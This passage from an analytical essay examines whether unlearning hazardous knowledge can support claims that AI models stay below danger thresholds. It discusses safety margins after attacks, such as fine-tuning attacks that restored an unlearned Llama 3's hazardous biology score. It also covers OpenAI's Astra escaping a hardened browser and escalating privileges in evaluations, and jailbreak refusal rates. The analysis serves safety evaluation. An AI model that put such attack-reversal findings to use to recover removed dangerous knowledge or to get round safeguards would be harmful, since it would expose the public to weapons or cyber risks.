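Search tools are the most immediate problem for unlearning, since a model can look up facts that it no longer has, but how much this matters is an open question. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their own field on the web, and that the same may be true of models. If so, removing knowledge would still hinder a model with web access, because it would be less able to choose search terms and identify reliable sources. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. An experiment could compare a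 filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one on difficult tasks, giving both the same search tools. Casper and colleagues consider making open-weight models resistant to such tools an unsolved problem.

A company that keeps its weights private can repeat its tests when conditions change. OpenAI requires a new assessment if it starts to offer fine-tuning, publishes the weights or adds significant new features. A claim about an open-weight model has to allow for future tools from the beginning, because the developer can't withdraw the model when the claim stops being true.

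### How wide a margin?

These uncertainties are usually handled by leaving a safety margin. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy also once called for a sixfold buffer in scale, so that tests would show a model was nearing a threshold before further training took it across.

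In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict such buffers with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk of doing so minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly. The current policy sets no fixed number, and Anthropic says it can't yet describe in great detail the tests that will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

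For an unlearned model, the margin should be measured after an attack. Let W(M) again be the worst hazard score within the attackers' budget, τ the score at which the developer would no longer rule out the threshold, and g an allowance for better tools and methods while the claim is meant to hold. The condition is then

W(M) + g < τ.

Attacks by Che and colleagues raised the hazardous biology score of an RMU version of Llama 3 from 26% to 57%. If the danger threshold τ were 60%, a developer who tested the model only before any attack would report a margin of 34 points. The real margin would be at most three points, and a very small improvement in attackers' methods would eliminate it. The 60% threshold is only an example, because no one has established which WMDP score corresponds to a developer's threshold.

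The allowance g is hard to estimate for any model, and harder for an unlearned one. Like an ordinary model, an unlearned model may improve with new tools and better prompting, but it may also suddenly recover knowledge when somebody finds an attack that works. Past improvements in prompting are a poor guide to the size of the resulting jump in score, but the original model's score gives some idea of it.

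### Where the argument could work

The claim that a model stays below a danger threshold because it lacks knowledge is most plausible for a fairly small model that its developer trained on filtered data and that never came close to a threshold in general ability. The developer could then fine-tune the model on hazardous text, give it web access and compare it with existing models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model still fell well short of the threshold, filtering would have widened the margin, but the model might have been below the threshold anyway. To show that filtering kept it there, the developer would need to run the same attack on an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

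The argument is much weaker for a frontier model that was above a threshold until its developer applied RMU or a similar method. Short attacks have reversed most such methods, so the claim of durability fails if an attacker has the weights. If the weights stay private, unlearning may still prevent ordinary users from getting help. It is then a safeguard on a dangerous model, and the developer should describe it that way and keep the security measures that the original model requires.

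Unlearning offers the least in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first model the company placed at its Critical level. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had one. The wording of the threshold had not changed, though Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its framework.

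Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system.

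A few working attacks were good evidence that Astra had the capability, but supporting a claim that it lacked the capability would have required every reasonable attempt to elicit it to fail. Removing facts would be a poor response because Astra discovered flaws that were in no training document, so no forget set could have contained them.

### What developers rely on

OpenAI describes Astra's safeguards as refusal training, classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. *Path to Astra* does not list unlearning among them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

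Anthropic's plan for known chemical and biological weapons also relies on safeguards around the model rather than on the model being ignorant of the subject. The company intends to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls.

Inability arguments have become harder to make in general. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that the threshold was getting harder to rule out confidently and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the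 model.

This trend gives developers a reason to be interested in unlearning, which could in principle restore an inability argument in one field for a model that is highly capable everywhere else. Of the cases described here, the gpt-oss release comes closest to this, and its evidence came from fine-tuning the model, not from the filter.

Unlearning would have an even smaller role under a newer proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December that draws partly on TechCrunch, describes a plan by OpenAI's leaders for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed a limit. Alongside other tests, the main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub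 Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average loss per token, so a change in the loss on one small subject hardly affects it. Suppose virology makes up 0.1% of the test text and unlearning raises the loss on that part from 2 to 4. The average loss rises by 0.002 and perplexity by about 0.2%. A model could therefore lose all its knowledge of virology and remain on the same side of a perplexity limit.
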